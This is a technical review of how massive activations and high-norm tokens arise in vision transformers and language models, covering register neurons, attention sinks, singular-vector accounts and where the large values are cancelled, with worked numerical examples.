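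Another possible explanation is that the softmax makes a head attend somewhere even when no token is useful, and a token with a massive activation could provide a harmless target. The best evidence comes from language models. When Sun's group trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head, massive activations disappeared. They remained when the group fixed the extra key and value at zero, so an empty place to attend was not enough to prevent them.

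The softmax can't be the whole cause in vision models, because DINO and MAE use it too. Large activations in general don't require it either. Fahradyan's group found them in a residual MLP trained on handwritten digits and in ResNet18, a convolutional network, neither of which has attention layers. In ResNet18 they grew gradually from layer to layer, with no clear onset, so they may not have the same cause as the sudden jumps in vision transformers.

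#### Labels for the whole image, and attention across it

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, trace high-norm patches to a shortcut they call lazy aggregation. A label such as "dog" applies to the whole image and doesn't specify where the dog is. Background patches are usually plentiful, and global attention lets information about the dog spread into them, so the model can classify the image correctly from the background tokens.

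To measure this, they find the patch whose output vector is most similar to the vector for the whole image. The Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images where that patch falls inside the box that human annotators drew around the object. A ResNet trained with class labels scored 68.4, while a vision transformer scored only 42.7. When Shi's group hid the half of the patches most similar to the [CLS] output, the transformer's accuracy didn't fall, so its output resembled many patches whose pixels it didn't need.

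They then tried to weaken each suspected cause. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the proportion of background patches by about 10 percent. This raised the Point-in-Box score from 44 to 52 but lowered classification accuracy from 62 to 55 percent. In a separate ViT-Small, restricting every attention layer to small windows raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 and lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 percent. Both changes shifted the most image-like patches towards the object. But the Point-in-Box score doesn't measure norms, so these experiments don't show that either change prevents massive activations. Swin has high-norm tokens despite its windowed attention, which is a reason to doubt that restricting attention prevents them.

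Shi and colleagues also show that background bias and high norms can occur separately. Their proposed remedy, LazyStrike, builds the image summary from selected patches.

| Model | High-norm patches | Point-in-Box score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT trained with class labels | yes | 42.7 |
| The same, with registers | no | 41.5 |
| The same, with LazyStrike | no | 55.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT | yes | 39.8 |
| The same, with registers | no | 37.6 |
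| DINO ViT | no | about 45 |
| The same, with LazyStrike | no | 69.7 |

Registers remove the high norms but leave the background bias, and DINO has the bias without the high norms, so the bias alone can't be enough to cause them. It could still be a precondition. In a supervised ViT-B, the Point-in-Box score was low from the start of training and barely changed, whereas the high norms in DINOv2 ViT-g emerged only after a third of training. Shi's group therefore sees high norms as a later symptom of the shortcut.

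LazyStrike provides the most direct support for that view, because it reduced both problems in the supervised ViT. It smooths each patch vector across its channels, then forms the image summary by averaging, for each channel, the patches whose values changed least. However, besides changing how the model uses the background, this selection rule may discourage massive activations directly, whatever caused them, because smoothing strongly alters an isolated spike.

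This explanation also doesn't fully account for DINOv2, whose larger models develop high-norm patches even though they are trained with a patch-level objective as well as an image-level one. Models can therefore develop these patches without being trained only on whole-image labels.

#### Protection against small changes

Fahradyan's group offers an explanation that doesn't involve attention. They analyse neurons that switch on when their input crosses a threshold. If one entry of the input is very large and the neuron gives it enough weight, the input lies far from the threshold. A small change to the image is then unlikely to switch the neuron on or off, so the network's output should be more stable. In their experiments, large activations and resistance to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to cause errors) appeared together late in training.

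Setting the four largest activations in ViT-Tiny to zero raised the number of thresholds close to an input, averaged over images, from 47.6 to 62.0. The proportion of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.8 to 21.9 percent. Removing four random activations had little effect. This shows that the large activations helped keep the trained model stable, but not that they developed for that reason. Stability is also a more plausible explanation for [CLS], which the classifier uses, than for a few background patches, because a massive activation in one patch does not directly stabilise the other 250.

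#### The starting weights

Shinnick's group kept the architecture, images and labels the same and changed only the initial weights. They first trained a small transformer on sequences of nested brackets, with some closing brackets hidden. The task contains no images, but the model must track which brackets are still open. They then copied and tiled its roughly one million weights to fill the 85 million in a ViT-B, and trained that model on ImageNet-1k in the usual way.

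Compared with a model that started from random weights, this model had weaker high-norm patches:

| Measurement, on 200 images | Random start | Bracket-trained start |
|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens above the high-norm cutoff | 2.20% | 1.39% |
| Separation between ordinary and high-norm groups | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| Peak share of attention that high-norm patches receive | 50.4% | 17.7% |

The separation score compares the height of the high-norm peak in a histogram with the height of the valley before it, on a logarithmic scale. The peak was about 20 times as high as the valley in the ordinary model and about 4 times as high in the model with the new starting weights. The researchers treat a score of at least 0.5 as a sign of a distinct high-norm group. Both models meet that threshold, so the new starting weights reduced the phenomenon without eliminating it.

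The attention figures use a different cutoff, counting any patch whose norm is more than three times the median for its image. The drop from 50.4 to 17.7 percent could mean that fewer patches passed this cutoff, that each one received less attention, or both. The figures exclude attention to and from [CLS], so they aren't directly comparable with the [CLS] attention maps in other studies.

This is the best evidence that architecture and training data don't fully determine the strength of high-norm patches. Both models used a softmax and learned from the same whole-image labels, but the one that started from bracket-trained weights put much less attention on high-norm patches and reached 79.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.6 percent for the one that started from random weights. The accuracy gain disappeared when Shinnick's group used the stronger DeiT-III training recipe. Object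 localisation still improved by 7.7 points, which is consistent with cleaner patch tokens but doesn't measure their norms.

To find out which of the copied weights mattered, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the entries of selected matrices before training on images. Shuffling destroys the learned structure but keeps the same numbers. When they shuffled the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, high-norm patches remained weak. When they shuffled the value and output matrices, which determine what attention adds to each token, the high-norm patches and the attention to them returned to roughly their usual levels. The benefit of the copied weights therefore came mainly from what attention wrote into the residual stream, from which the MLPs later produce the jump in norm.

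## How a few MLP neurons create them

Only a few neurons in the MLP produce the jump in norm. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and showed that moving their activity to another patch moves the high norm there. They worked mainly on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and repeated the analysis on DINOv2 ViT-L. Another group, studying DINOv2 ViT-g, found that the network's weights alone predict the direction of high-norm tokens. The two results are fairly consistent, but neither explains why some patches are affected and others aren't.

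### From the MLP to the attention sink

In both models, the largest attention weight from [CLS] to any patch rises right after the MLP where the norms jump (layer 6 in OpenCLIP and layer 17 in DINOv2, counting from 0). This suggests that the MLP increases the norms of a few tokens, and that this makes them attention sinks in the next attention layers. The order alone doesn't prove this, because the corner patches of DINOv2 Base attract attention well before their norms grow.

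Jiang's group therefore looked for something in the MLP that they could change. They averaged the activation of every neuron in OpenCLIP's layer 6 over 1,000 images, once at the patch with the highest norm and once at a random ordinary patch. At ordinary patches, the averages were spread fairly evenly around the centre. At the high-norm patch, most were close to zero, and fewer than 10 of the layer's 3,072 neurons had consistently large activations. In layer 17 of DINOv2 ViT-L, fewer than 25 of 4,096 neurons did.

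These neurons' activation maps match the maps of token norms almost exactly. Each neuron fires at all the high-norm patches in an image, not just those with the largest norms. It does so even when the patches' locations change between images, so it isn't a detector for one position.

The neurons' output weights explain why their firing enlarges a few channels rather than the whole vector. The group plotted the size of every entry in the $W_2$ columns of four register neurons in layer 5 of OpenCLIP. Channels 579 and 408 repeatedly had large entries. Random neurons from the same layer had no such pattern.

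An invented example illustrates how much the shared channels matter. Suppose ten neurons each have an activation of 10 and an entry of 2 in channel 579. Together they add 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 to that channel. If their large entries were in ten different channels, each channel would gain only 20, and the whole update would have a length of about 63. Ten ordinary neurons with the same activations, each with 768 entries of about 0.05 and random signs, would add a vector of length 44 spread over every channel. The sum reaches 200 only if the ten entries in channel 579 have the same sign, which the published plot doesn't show because it gives absolute values.

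### The search for register neurons

Jiang and colleagues find the neurons with a short algorithm:

1. Run a set of images through the model and list the patches in each image whose norm exceeds a cutoff.
2. For every MLP neuron up to a chosen layer, average the activation over the listed patches of each image.
3. Average the result over all images.
4. Rank the neurons from all the searched layers in one list and keep the top $k$.

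For $M$ images, with $O_i$ for the high-norm patches of image $i$, the score of neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$s_{\ell,n}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i}a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$$

where $a_{\ell,n}(i,p)$ is the neuron's activation at patch $p$. An image with six high-norm patches counts as much as an image with one. Images with none have to be left out, because the formula would divide by zero.

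| Model | Norm cutoff | Layers searched, counted from 0 | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 75 | 0 to 5 | 10 of 18,432 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 150 | 0 to 17 | 45 of 73,728 |

In OpenCLIP, the search stops at layer 5, one layer before the jump. The ten neurons it returns fire at patches whose norms are still ordinary, and changing them also changes the activations in layer 6. They are separate from the few layer 6 neurons that were highly active at the high-norm patch. So the network has already marked the patches that will become high-norm by layer 5. In DINOv2, the search includes the layer of the jump, so it can return both the neurons that write the large values and earlier ones that lead to them.

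The score has two weaknesses. It doesn't compare high-norm patches with ordinary ones, so a neuron that fires strongly on every patch would also rank highly. It also ignores the output weights, so a neuron that fires strongly but writes little can rank as high as one that writes a large value. The activation maps and the experiments below partly address both weaknesses, but someone applying the algorithm to a new model would have to repeat those checks.

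The settings also need adjusting for each model, as Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, point out. They choose the layers with a ratio instead. For a weight matrix $W$ and a real input $z$, they compare the length of the output with the length that a random input $\tilde z$ of the same size would produce:

$$\mathrm{NFN}=\frac{\lVert Wz\rVert}{\lVert W\tilde z\rVert}$$

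Suppose a matrix with 1,000 input channels stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the others alone. A random input has only a small component along the stretched direction, so its length grows by about 5 percent. An input entirely along that direction grows tenfold, so the ratio of its gain to the random input's is about 9.5. High ratios therefore mark the layers where real tokens line up with the directions the weights amplify most. Hong and colleagues report that the peaks coincide with the layers where sinks become prominent. Their method removes only part of the manual work, because someone must still choose how many layers, patches and neurons to keep.

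One pass of the search can also miss neurons. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted the token norms of the image encoder SigLIP2-So400 on 10,000 images and found two separate groups of high-norm tokens. Filtering out the neurons from the first search removed only the more prominent group. To suppress both, they had to search again in the edited model and filter both sets of neurons together. A single short list of neurons may therefore be enough for OpenCLIP and DINOv2 but not for every model.

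### Moving a high norm to another patch

To test whether register neurons cause the high norms, Jiang's group changed these neurons' activations while the model was running. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation across all tokens to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. If a neuron had activations of 0.1, 8, 0.2 and 6 at four patches and they chose the third, the new values would be 0, 0, 8 and 0. The rest of the network then ran as usual.

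They chose a random patch in each image and measured norms and [CLS] attention in the last layer. After the edit, the chosen patch had a high norm and received strong [CLS] attention, while the maximum of both values among the other patches was low. The same edit worked in DINOv2 ViT-L. They could also create several high-norm patches at once and arrange them in the shape of a heart.

Because the destination was random, the result shows that a patch becomes high-norm if these neurons fire there, even if it doesn't come from plain background. The same edit can also move the high norm to an added token that isn't part of the image and starts as a vector of zeros, which is how test-time registers produce cleaner attention maps. Switching the neurons off, by contrast, lowers the model's accuracy.

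The edit also supports the link between norms and sinks, since attention moved with the norm. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the massive activations, because copying a neuron's activation moves its whole output column. That column includes many small entries, any of which could affect the keys that attract attention.

#### The controls with random neurons

To test whether editing any ten neurons would disturb the model enough to create a high norm, Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment in OpenCLIP with random neurons, taking the same number from each layer as in the original set. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a random patch, and the patch's norm stayed low.

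The norm stayed low even when the group gave each random neuron the highest activation of a corresponding register neuron, so strong firing is not sufficient. The remaining difference is where a neuron's output goes, which is consistent with the large weights in channels 579 and 408 and with the invented example above.

The controls do not show that the model has only ten such neurons, or that all ten are necessary. A random sample from more than 18,000 neurons would rarely include another one with the right output weights. A stricter control would select neurons that have large output weights in channels 579 and 408 but don't normally fire at high-norm patches, and force them to fire. If this produced high norms, the output weights would be enough, whatever the neurons usually respond to. Reducing only those two weights in the real register neurons would test whether their other output weights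 contribute anything.

### One direction for every image

*SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) starts with the direction of the high-norm tokens instead of the neurons that produce them. In the last layer of DINOv2 ViT-g, on 500 ImageNet images, these tokens had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for the others. The average angle between high-norm tokens from the same image was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees between patch tokens in general. The direction also varied little between images. When the high-norm tokens were averaged within each image, the averages from different images were 5.5 degrees apart.

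A direction that is almost the same for every image probably comes from the weights. The group compared how it arises to the power method, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix amplifies most. Repeatedly multiplying almost any starting vector by the same matrix turns it towards that direction, and the vector keeps growing if the matrix stretches that direction by a factor above one. A vision transformer also transforms each token many times, but with different weights in each block.

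To make the comparison exact, they replaced each block with an approximate matrix:

- **Attention.** They assumed that the input has only one token. The softmax then gives it a weight of 1, the queries and keys drop out, and only the value and output matrices remain.
- **LayerNorm.** They kept the centring and the gains but left out the division by the standard deviation.
- **MLP.** They fed its nonlinear part 100,000 random inputs and fitted the linear map that best reproduced the outputs.

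If $A_i$ and $C_i$ are the resulting matrices for attention and the MLP in block $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix that represents the residual stream, then apart from constant terms the block multiplies a token by

$$E_i=(I+C_i)(I+A_i)$$

and all the blocks up to that point multiply it by

$$G_i=E_iE_{i-1}\cdots E_0$$

The direction that $G_i$ stretches most is its leading right singular vector. $G_i$ maps this vector onto the direction of its leading left singular vector and scales its length by the leading singular value. The group used the leading left singular vector to predict the direction of high-norm tokens after block $i$.

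They compared the predictions with the directions measured from layer 15 onwards, where high-norm tokens become visible. After layer 20, the prediction from $G_i$ was very close to the measured direction. The prediction from a single block's attention matrix was less accurate, but it stayed less than 40 degrees from the measured direction after layer 19. Two random directions in a space with this many channels would be nearly at right angles, so 40 degrees is far from chance. The predicted directions also picked out the high-norm tokens in an image as isolated points, which a random direction did not.

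As a rough causal test, Wang and colleagues capped the singular values of every linear layer at 2.0, 1.5 or 1.3. Lower caps left fewer high-norm tokens, with smaller norms, although too low a cap seemed to damage the features. Strong amplification somewhere in the network is evidently necessary, but the test doesn't show where because it changed every layer at once. The group eventually repaired the network by briefly fine-tuning selected singular values, which gave smoother feature maps.

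#### A two-channel example

Take a token with just two channels and a block that multiplies it by

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix stretches the direction (2, 1) by a factor of 1.4, turning (2, 1) into (2.8, 1.4). It shrinks the perpendicular direction, (1, −2), to 0.4 times its length. The table shows two tokens that start at right angles to each other and pass through the same block four times.

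| Blocks passed | Token A | Token B | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 1 | (1.20, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) | 37.9° |
| 2 | (1.60, 0.72) | (0.72, 0.52) | 11.6° |
| 3 | (2.21, 1.07) | (1.07, 0.60) | 3.3° |
| 4 | (3.08, 1.53) | (1.53, 0.79) | 1.0° |

After four blocks, the first channel of each token is about twice the second, as in (2, 1), and the original difference in direction has almost disappeared. After ten blocks, the two tokens' lengths would be about 26 and 13, and each further block would multiply both by 1.4. High-norm tokens from different images could come to point the same way through this process without sharing any image content.

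In this example all the blocks are identical and the matrix is symmetric, so the leading left and right singular vectors are both (2, 1), scaled to length one. Real blocks differ from one another and their matrices aren't symmetric, so the SINDER calculation needs the left singular vector of the whole product.

In the example, token B also grows, even though it starts with a smaller component along (2, 1) than token A. Only a token exactly along (1, −2) would keep shrinking. If the linear account described a real network, nearly every patch would eventually become high-norm, but in DINOv2 ViT-g only a little over 2 percent do.

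### How the two accounts fit together

Both accounts can explain why the direction is the same for every image. In the neuron account, the same few neurons write to the same few channels each time. The singular-vector account predicts the whole direction from the weights alone, which is a stricter test than finding two channels that stand out.

The register neurons and the leading singular vectors may describe the same weights. In the invented example with ten neurons, $W_2$ has ten entries of 2 in the row for channel 579. If those ten neurons fire equally, with a combined input of length one, the channel receives 2√10, or about 6.3. A matrix of the same shape with only random entries of about 0.05 would stretch any input by at most about 4.2. The leading left singular vector of this $W_2$ would therefore lean towards channel 579, and the right singular vector towards the pattern in which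 the ten neurons fire together. Register neurons would then explain why one singular value is so large. This follows from the algebra but has not been measured, because the groups analysed different models. Comparing the register neurons of DINOv2 ViT-L with the singular vectors of its layer-17 MLP would test it directly.

They differ more on how the norm grows. Repeated multiplication suggests steady growth over many blocks, while Jiang's group saw a jump at a single MLP. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025), a later paper by the SINDER researchers, describes the growth in DINOv2 as gradual, with a direction that changes between layers, and contrasts it with the sudden jumps in language models. Model size could account for the disagreement, since the gradual growth was seen in the 40-block giant model and the jump in the 24-block Large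 model.

The close fit of the product $G_i$ in DINOv2 ViT-g shows that the weights up to a given layer determine the direction, but not that every block contributes to it. The same study gives the example of LLaMA2-7B, a language model in which the large values arise in one early layer and then barely change. A product of all the layers would still predict the right direction at layer 20, because it contains that early layer.

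The neuron account explains more than the linear account about which patches get massive activations, because register neurons fire at some patches and not at others. The linear account applies the same matrices to every token. It leaves out the MLP's nonlinearity, LayerNorm's rescaling, and attention between tokens, which are the steps that could separate one token from another. But the neuron account doesn't explain why the neurons fire at those particular patches.

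### What makes the neurons fire

One possible explanation, from studies of language models, is that the MLP responds to a trigger direction in its input. Wang and colleagues found that the MLP that creates high-norm tokens in LLaMA2-7B strongly amplifies only one input direction, its leading right singular vector. Tokens at the start of a text have a large component along this direction, and the MLP raises their average norm from 3.49 to 932.25. The same words in second position usually have a much smaller component, and their norms stay ordinary.

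Sun and colleagues, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a language-model MLP can respond so selectively. LLaMA2-7B uses a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the input together. For the channels with massive activations, the output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised token, $s$ is the trigger direction and $\lambda$ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token with ten times as much of the trigger direction receives a hundred times as large an update. This would keep most tokens ordinary, unlike the linear example, in which the updates would differ only tenfold.

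Sun's group found that the affected channels share nearly the same trigger direction, but *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a later study of language models, reports that these channels have no distinctive direction in common and stand out instead for unusually high quadratic gain. LayerNorm's counterpart in language models may also contribute. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the normalization gains applied just before the MLP amplify the first token more than the others, although the MLP produces most of the increase.

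Massive activations don't require a gated MLP. DINOv2 ViT-g has one, but ViT-L uses a plain GELU MLP and also develops high-norm patches. When Sun's group trained language models with different designs, the largest activation reached 3,818 with a gated MLP and 3,369 with a GELU one. It fell to 688 when they replaced the MLPs with linear layers and to 637 when they replaced them with extra attention layers. In those two designs, the large values built up gradually over many layers. Attention can therefore produce large activations without any MLP neurons, though nonlinear MLPs make the growth sudden and efficient.

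Tokens in vision transformers don't reach the trigger direction the way they do in language models. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every text and move it towards the trigger direction. A patch in a vision transformer attends to every other patch from the first block onwards, so no position is restricted to attending to itself. Wang and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in text models such as BERT, where attention also runs in both directions, and suggested that one-way attention may be part of the cause. It can't be a general requirement, because vision transformers have high-norm tokens without it.

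Attention must still play some part in images if the choice of patch depends on whether it resembles its neighbours, because MLP neurons can respond to a patch's surroundings only if an earlier attention layer has brought that information into the token. The shuffling experiment with bracket-trained weights also suggests a role for attention, since high-norm patches returned when the researchers scrambled attention's output. The fixed corner sinks of DINOv2 Base suggest that position may matter too. Jiang's group name attention layers and positional encodings as possible contributors but didn't examine them.

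*Mind the Spike* (2026) studies vision-language models, which pass image tokens into a language model. It reports that a component shared between image tokens predicts how closely each token aligns with an inherited trigger direction. This locates the massive activations more precisely than whether a token comes from the background. The equivalent test for an ordinary vision transformer would measure how much each attention layer, each MLP and the position vector add along the input weights of the register neurons. This would show which of them makes the neurons fire at one blue patch of sky and not at the next.

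## How they persist and where they are removed

Once a layer writes a massive activation, the value usually stays nearly the same size for many layers, because nothing in a pre-norm network makes it decay. In some models, a late block subtracts it. In others, it is still there after the last block, and either the final LayerNorm shrinks it or the model discards the token that holds it. All of these outcomes can produce a clean map of output features, but they leave the patch tokens in different states.

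### Why a large value stays

Take one channel of one token. Let $x_0$ be its value on entering the first block, and let $u_\ell$ be everything that block $\ell$ adds to it, from attention and MLP together. After block $n$ the value is

$$x_n=x_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}u_\ell$$

Every term in the sum has a weight of one, no matter how many blocks earlier it was added.

| Block | Adds to the channel | Value afterwards |
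|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5 |
| 1 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | +300.0 | 300.2 |
| 4 | +0.9 | 301.1 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 300.7 |
| 6 | +1.2 | 301.9 |
| 7 | −0.5 | 301.4 |
| 8 | −300.8 | 0.6 |

Blocks 4 to 7 together change the total by only 1.2. Ordinary updates of about this size would not remove the large value. Even if every block subtracted 1, lowering the value by 300 would take 300 blocks, and ViT-L has 24. The updates also don't grow with the stream, because each layer computes them from a normalised copy. The value comes down only if some layer writes a large negative number into the same channel of the same token.

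LayerNorm obscures the size of the value that layer has to cancel. In the 1,024-channel token from the first section, an entry of 300 reaches the next layer as 31.80, and an entry of 320 reaches it as 31.83. The only other difference is that the remaining entries shrink slightly, from 0.106 to 0.100. The simplest solution is to subtract a fixed amount learned in training, which works only if the value is nearly the same in every image. If the value had reached 320 after block 7 in another image, subtracting 300.8 would have left about 19. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the largest values in CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L do stay close to their averages across images, so a fixed subtraction could remove most of them.

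### Rise, plateau and fall in language models

The clearest account of how massive activations appear, persist and disappear comes from language models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the three largest channel values through Llama and Qwen models and plotted what each attention layer and each MLP added. The values rise sharply in one or two early layers, stay level through the middle of the network, and fall back to an ordinary size near the end. They call the blocks that cause the rise and the fall step-up and step-down blocks, counting each attention layer and each MLP as a separate block. The table converts their block numbers to ordinary layers, counted from 1.

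| Language model | Layers | Where the value is written | Where it is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | MLP of layer 2 | MLP of layer 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | MLP of layer 4 | MLP of layer 39, attention of layer 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | MLPs of layers 4 and 5 | MLP of layer 27, attention of layer 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | MLP of layer 5 | MLPs of layers 45 to 47, attention of layer 48 |
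| Qwen3-8B | 36 | MLP of layer 7 | MLPs of layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | MLP of layer 7 | attention of layer 40 |

Between the layers that create a massive activation and those that cancel it, each layer's contribution to the affected channels is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the activation itself. The cancelling layers add values of about the same size as the activation, with the opposite sign. MLPs create all of the massive activations in these models, but attention layers do some of the cancelling, and in Qwen3-14B an attention layer does all of it.

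The MLPs that write massive activations and those that cancel them seem to work in the same way. An MLP's gain for a channel is how strongly it can amplify its input into that channel. In LLaMA2-7B, the affected channels had exceptionally high gain only in the layers that write or cancel the massive activations. A cancelling MLP can use one fixed response for all the tokens with massive activations, because they look almost the same after normalisation.

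A plausible reason that language models remove massive activations before the output is that they are trained to predict the next word from the final state of every token, including the first. If the large values remained, the final normalisation would turn the tokens that carry them into nearly identical vectors, and the model would make nearly the same prediction after each of them, whatever the text. This reason doesn't always apply to vision transformers, because their training loss may not use the patch tokens at all.

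### Why later layers don't correct it

The value stays in the sum unless a layer subtracts it, which any layer in the plateau could in principle do. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) proposes that the layers after the onset show "read-blindness", meaning that they take little input from the affected channels while continuing to write to them. A layer whose output hardly depends on a channel has no good basis for correcting it.

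Its measure comes from the weights. A matrix that reads the stream has one column per channel, and the length of the column determines how strongly the matrix responds to that channel. Let $r_k$ be the squared length of column $k$ divided by the average squared length of all the columns. The blindness score is

$$\frac{1}{1+r_k}$$

An average channel scores 0.5, and a channel whose weights in the matrix are all zero scores 1. For matrices that write to the stream, the paper uses rows instead of columns. It takes each channel's highest score across layers, then reports the median over the massive channels. The table gives the scores converted back to $r_k$, as a range across four language models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters.

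| Matrix | Blindness score | Squared weight relative to an average channel |
|---|---|---|
| Value (reads) | 0.70–0.78 | 0.28–0.43 |
| Query (reads) | 0.63–0.66 | 0.52–0.59 |
| MLP input (reads) | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Key (reads) | 0.53–0.59 | 0.69–0.89 |
| Attention output (writes) | 0.49–0.51 | 0.96–1.04 |
| MLP output (writes) | 0.49 | 1.04 |

The blindness is systematic in the value and MLP input matrices, where nearly every massive channel scored higher than nearly every other channel, but it is far from complete. Even in the value matrix, at the layer where the effect is strongest, the column for a massive channel is typically more than half as long as average. The massive channel would still dominate what the layer receives, because an entry that reaches the layer as 32 would have about the effect of an 18 in an average channel, while the token's other entries are close to 0.1.

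The evidence is weakest for the key matrix. In a second test, its weights for the massive channels lay mostly along directions to which it responds little, but its total response to these channels is only slightly below average. A response this strong makes sense if the tokens with massive activations attract attention, because the attention a token gets depends on its key.

To test whether any one matrix was essential, the researchers trained variants of a 1.28-billion-parameter model in which they made chosen matrices orthogonal, or as close to orthogonal as their shape allows. These matrices respond about equally to every channel, so they could not become blind.

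| Version of the model | Largest activation | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,270 | 14.21 |
| Value matrix orthogonal and frozen | 2,080 | 14.67 |
| Value matrix orthogonal but trainable | 2,120 | 14.24 |
| MLP input matrices orthogonal and frozen | 681 | 13.67 |

Massive activations survived in every version. When the value matrix had to respond to the massive channels, the query and MLP matrices still responded weakly, and when the MLP had to respond, attention still responded weakly. Freezing the MLP input cut the largest activation by 70 percent. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's reduced capacity to learn, although its text predictions improved.

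In a training run of 20,000 steps, the MLP's weak reading of the channels that later became massive was clear by step 2,300, while its high gain into those channels was clear only by step 4,500. This order gives some further support to the account that weak reading allows the values to grow, but it doesn't alone show that one causes the other.

#### The disagreement about cancellation

*Which the Eye Fears* reports that no later layer subtracts the massive activation back to a normal range. This contradicts Sun and colleagues (2026), who identified layers that cancel massive activations. The difference may come from how *Which the Eye Fears* measures later updates. It calculates whether each layer's update has the same sign as the value already in the channel, then takes the median over layers. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the medians are positive for both attention and MLPs, so the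 typical layer slightly reinforces the value. But that model has 16 layers, so the median would hardly change even if the last layer subtracted the whole value.

Sun's group analysed published models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, while the models in *Which the Eye Fears* are smaller and were trained on only 5 billion tokens of text. The findings are compatible if most layers read the massive channels weakly and one or two late layers respond strongly enough to remove the value. An MLP can also cancel the value without reading the massive channel, by responding to some other feature of the token and writing the negative value.

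### How far this holds for images

Both accounts rest on experiments with language models. The first paper on registers contains a hint of unread channels in a vision model. Darcet and colleagues ran the object-finding algorithm LOST separately on OpenCLIP's keys, queries and values. The high-norm patches appeared as bright spots in the key and query maps, but the value map was smooth. They suggested that the value matrix filters out the outliers.

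This could explain why registers helped LOST with DINOv2 but not with OpenCLIP. On the VOC 2007 images, the percentage of correctly located objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with registers for DINOv2, where LOST used keys. It fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1, where LOST used values. Jiang and colleagues later saw the same filtering in OpenCLIP when they added test-time registers.

The language models match only partly, because their query matrices also give little weight to the massive channels, whereas the outliers show clearly in OpenCLIP's queries. The maps were also compared by eye, and they concern whole tokens rather than individual channels. A stricter test would need no images. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the register neurons write to channels 579 and 408. One could take the columns for these channels in the later query, key and value matrices, multiply each by its channel's LayerNorm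 gain, and compare its length with the average.

#### The drop in the last block of DINOv2 ViT-L

The released DINOv2 ViT-L is the best example of massive activations shrinking in a vision model. Its largest patch norm jumps in the eighteenth block and drops in the twenty-fourth and last, where Jiang and colleagues found it hard to tell outlier patches from normal ones. The individual activations that Sun and colleagues (2024) measured drop there too.

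Because the residual stream is a sum, the last block must have removed the large values by adding something close to their negative. Plotting the updates from its attention layer and MLP separately would show which one does this. The large values persist for far fewer layers than in language models. They are present after six of the 24 blocks in DINOv2 ViT-L, compared with 29 of the 32 layers in LLaMA2-7B. DINOv2 Base may follow the same pattern, since its norms are high in the middle layers and ordinary at the output.

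Other vision models have a rise without a fall:

| Model | State of the stream after the last block |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L, released version | the large values have gone |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, trained by Darcet's group on ImageNet-22k | some patches still have high norms |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | about 2 percent of tokens are roughly ten times as long as the rest |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | some patches still have high norms |
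| DINOv2 with registers | high norms only in the registers |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters, with registers | no high-norm patches, but a few channels are very large in every patch |

Massive activations disappear at the output in many language models and in one well-studied vision model, but this pattern does not hold for vision transformers in general.

The training objective explains some of the differences. A large value left in a background patch after the last block does not increase OpenCLIP's loss, whereas DINOv2's loss on individual patches encourages the model to restore such patches. But the giant model is also trained with that loss and leaves the values in place. One possible reason is that the teacher network produces the targets for the patch loss, so if the teacher leaves a large value in a plain patch, the student can match it by doing the same.

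Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model clears its patches either, since the two ViT-L models in the table have the same basic design and only the released one does so. The two were trained on different data and in different ways. Darcet's group trained its model directly, whereas the DINOv2 team trained the released one to imitate the giant model. The giant model doesn't clear its patches, which weakens the idea that the released model learned to do so by copying it.

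### Cancelling, rescaling and discarding

These forms of removal affect the rest of the token differently. An example is the patch with one entry of 300 and 1,023 entries of 1 or −1, whose final features can be compared after the last LayerNorm.

| What happens to the large value | Large channel | Each other channel (magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| The last block cancels it, leaving 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing cancels it, and LayerNorm has a gain of 1 everywhere | 31.8 | 0.1 |
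| Nothing cancels it, and LayerNorm has a gain of 0.03 in that channel | 0.95 | 0.1 |

Cancelling the large value brings the other channels back to full strength. Adding 300 to one channel left the values in the others intact, and LayerNorm stops shrinking them once the 300 is gone. The patch token does not fully recover, though. While the large value was present, every layer received nearly the same input from this token as from any other high-norm token, so its updates depended less on its own content than its neighbours' updates depended on theirs. In DINOv2 ViT-L this affects the last six blocks.

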